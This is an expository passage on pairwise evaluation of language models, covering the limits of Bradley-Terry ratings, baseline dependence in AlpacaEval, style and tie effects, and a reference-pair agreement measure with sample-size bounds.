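If M1 beats M2 and M2 beats M3, each with a probability of 74.1%, the odds are 2.86 in both cases. When M1 and M3 have never been compared directly, Bradley-Terry multiplies these odds to get 8.19, which gives M1 an 89.1% chance of beating M3. That means M1 would lose about one vote in nine. The true figure is 98.2%, or about one loss in 56 votes.

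If all three pairs are compared equally often, the best fit gives the right ranking but gets every probability wrong, with 78.9% for each of the first two comparisons and 93.4% for the third.

Averaging over prompts breaks the cycle condition, as pooling annotators does. Averaging the score gaps themselves would give 2, 2 and 4, which add up. But that requires many votes on each prompt, and most prompts receive few on a leaderboard where visitors write their own.

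The ratings also depend on which prompts visitors choose, even if the models and people's opinions of their answers stay the same. If visitors enter each prompt equally often, M1 leads M2 by 183 points and M2 leads M3 by 183, based on each pair's own votes. If 90% of visitors enter the first prompt, M1's lead over M2 grows to 460 points and M2's lead over M3 shrinks to 34.

### Opponents, style and ties

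AlpacaEval normally ranks models by their win rate against one fixed baseline. Xu and colleagues measured how much the ranking depends on that baseline. They ranked 20 models with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, using each model in turn as the baseline. Only 20% of the models kept the same rank under all 20 baselines. On average, the rankings from two baselines matched at 61% of positions.

The researchers found no cycles between whole models in these data after averaging over both orders. Rankings shifted because win rates didn't follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o each had a 50% win rate against the other, so under the formula they should have had the same win rate against Claude 3 Opus, but the actual rates were 72% and 68%. Sampling noise may explain some of the changes in rank, since small errors can swap models that are nearly equal.

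Comparing every model with every other, rather than with a fixed baseline, and fitting Bradley-Terry scores raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena's human votes from 0.814 to 0.854. Correcting for the judge's preference for long answers had a much larger effect, raising the correlation to 0.950 with the fixed baseline and 0.964 with all pairs compared.

Models can also gain rating points through style. Tripathi and colleagues took the three lowest-rated of six models on MT-Bench and rewrote their answers to sound more assertive. The three models' ratings rose considerably when based on direct comparisons and shifted less when based on grades.

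Leaderboard designers must also decide how to count ties. Suppose M1 beats a baseline in 60 votes, loses 30 and ties 10, while M2 wins 21, loses 9 and ties 70. Dropping ties ranks M2 higher, with 70% of the remaining votes against 67% for M1. Counting a tie as half a win for each side ranks M1 higher, by 65% to 56%. The first method measures how often a model wins when voters see a difference, while the second also reflects how often they see one. In Xing's analysis of Chatbot Arena votes, the treatment of ties determined whether the deviation from Bradley-Terry was statistically significant. Giving voters or judges a tie option can also change their behaviour. Xu and colleagues found that it increased both order effects and cycles in their language-model judges.

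### Agreement with reference pairs

Li (2026), in *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable*, proposes a more modest use of comparisons. Instead of deriving a rating, one states a distribution of labelled pairs and estimates how often a model's scores put each pair in the labelled order:

A = P( S(x, y⁺) > S(x, y⁻) )

Here S is any score the model assigns, y⁺ is the response the reference judge preferred, and y⁻ is the one it rejected. Benchmarks for reward models already report this share as accuracy. Li argues that a benchmark's figure is only an estimate of A, so it needs a margin of error and a statement of which pairs it represents.

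If the pairs are independent draws, Hoeffding's inequality gives the number needed to estimate A to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ:

K ≥ log(2/δ) / (2ε²)

At 95% confidence, 738 pairs are enough for a margin of error of 5 percentage points, and 4,612 are enough for 2 points. These sample sizes account only for sampling error, not for mistaken labels or pairs that don't represent the intended use.

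Li tested Qwen2.5 models on 5,120 pairs from RewardBench, using the average log-probability per token as the score. Agreement with the reference rose from 61.5% for the smallest base model to 77.1% for the largest instruction-tuned one, with margins of about 1.3 points. Agreement also varied widely by type of pair and tended to be higher on code than on safety questions and refusals, so the overall figure depends on the benchmark's mix of pairs.

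A is the probability of an event involving a random pair of responses, not a single response, and the unknown shift c(x) doesn't affect it. A also depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every score would leave A unchanged but change the Bradley-Terry probabilities whenever the scores differ. High agreement therefore doesn't show that the probabilities implied by a reward model are accurate.

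The highest possible rate of agreement between scores and single verdicts is often below 100%. In the running example, scores that match the judge perfectly would agree with single verdicts on 2/3 of comparisons between A and B, 3/4 of those between B and C, and 6/7 of those between A and C. With equal numbers of each comparison, the overall rate would be 76%. If the benchmark compared only A and C, the same scores would reach 86%.
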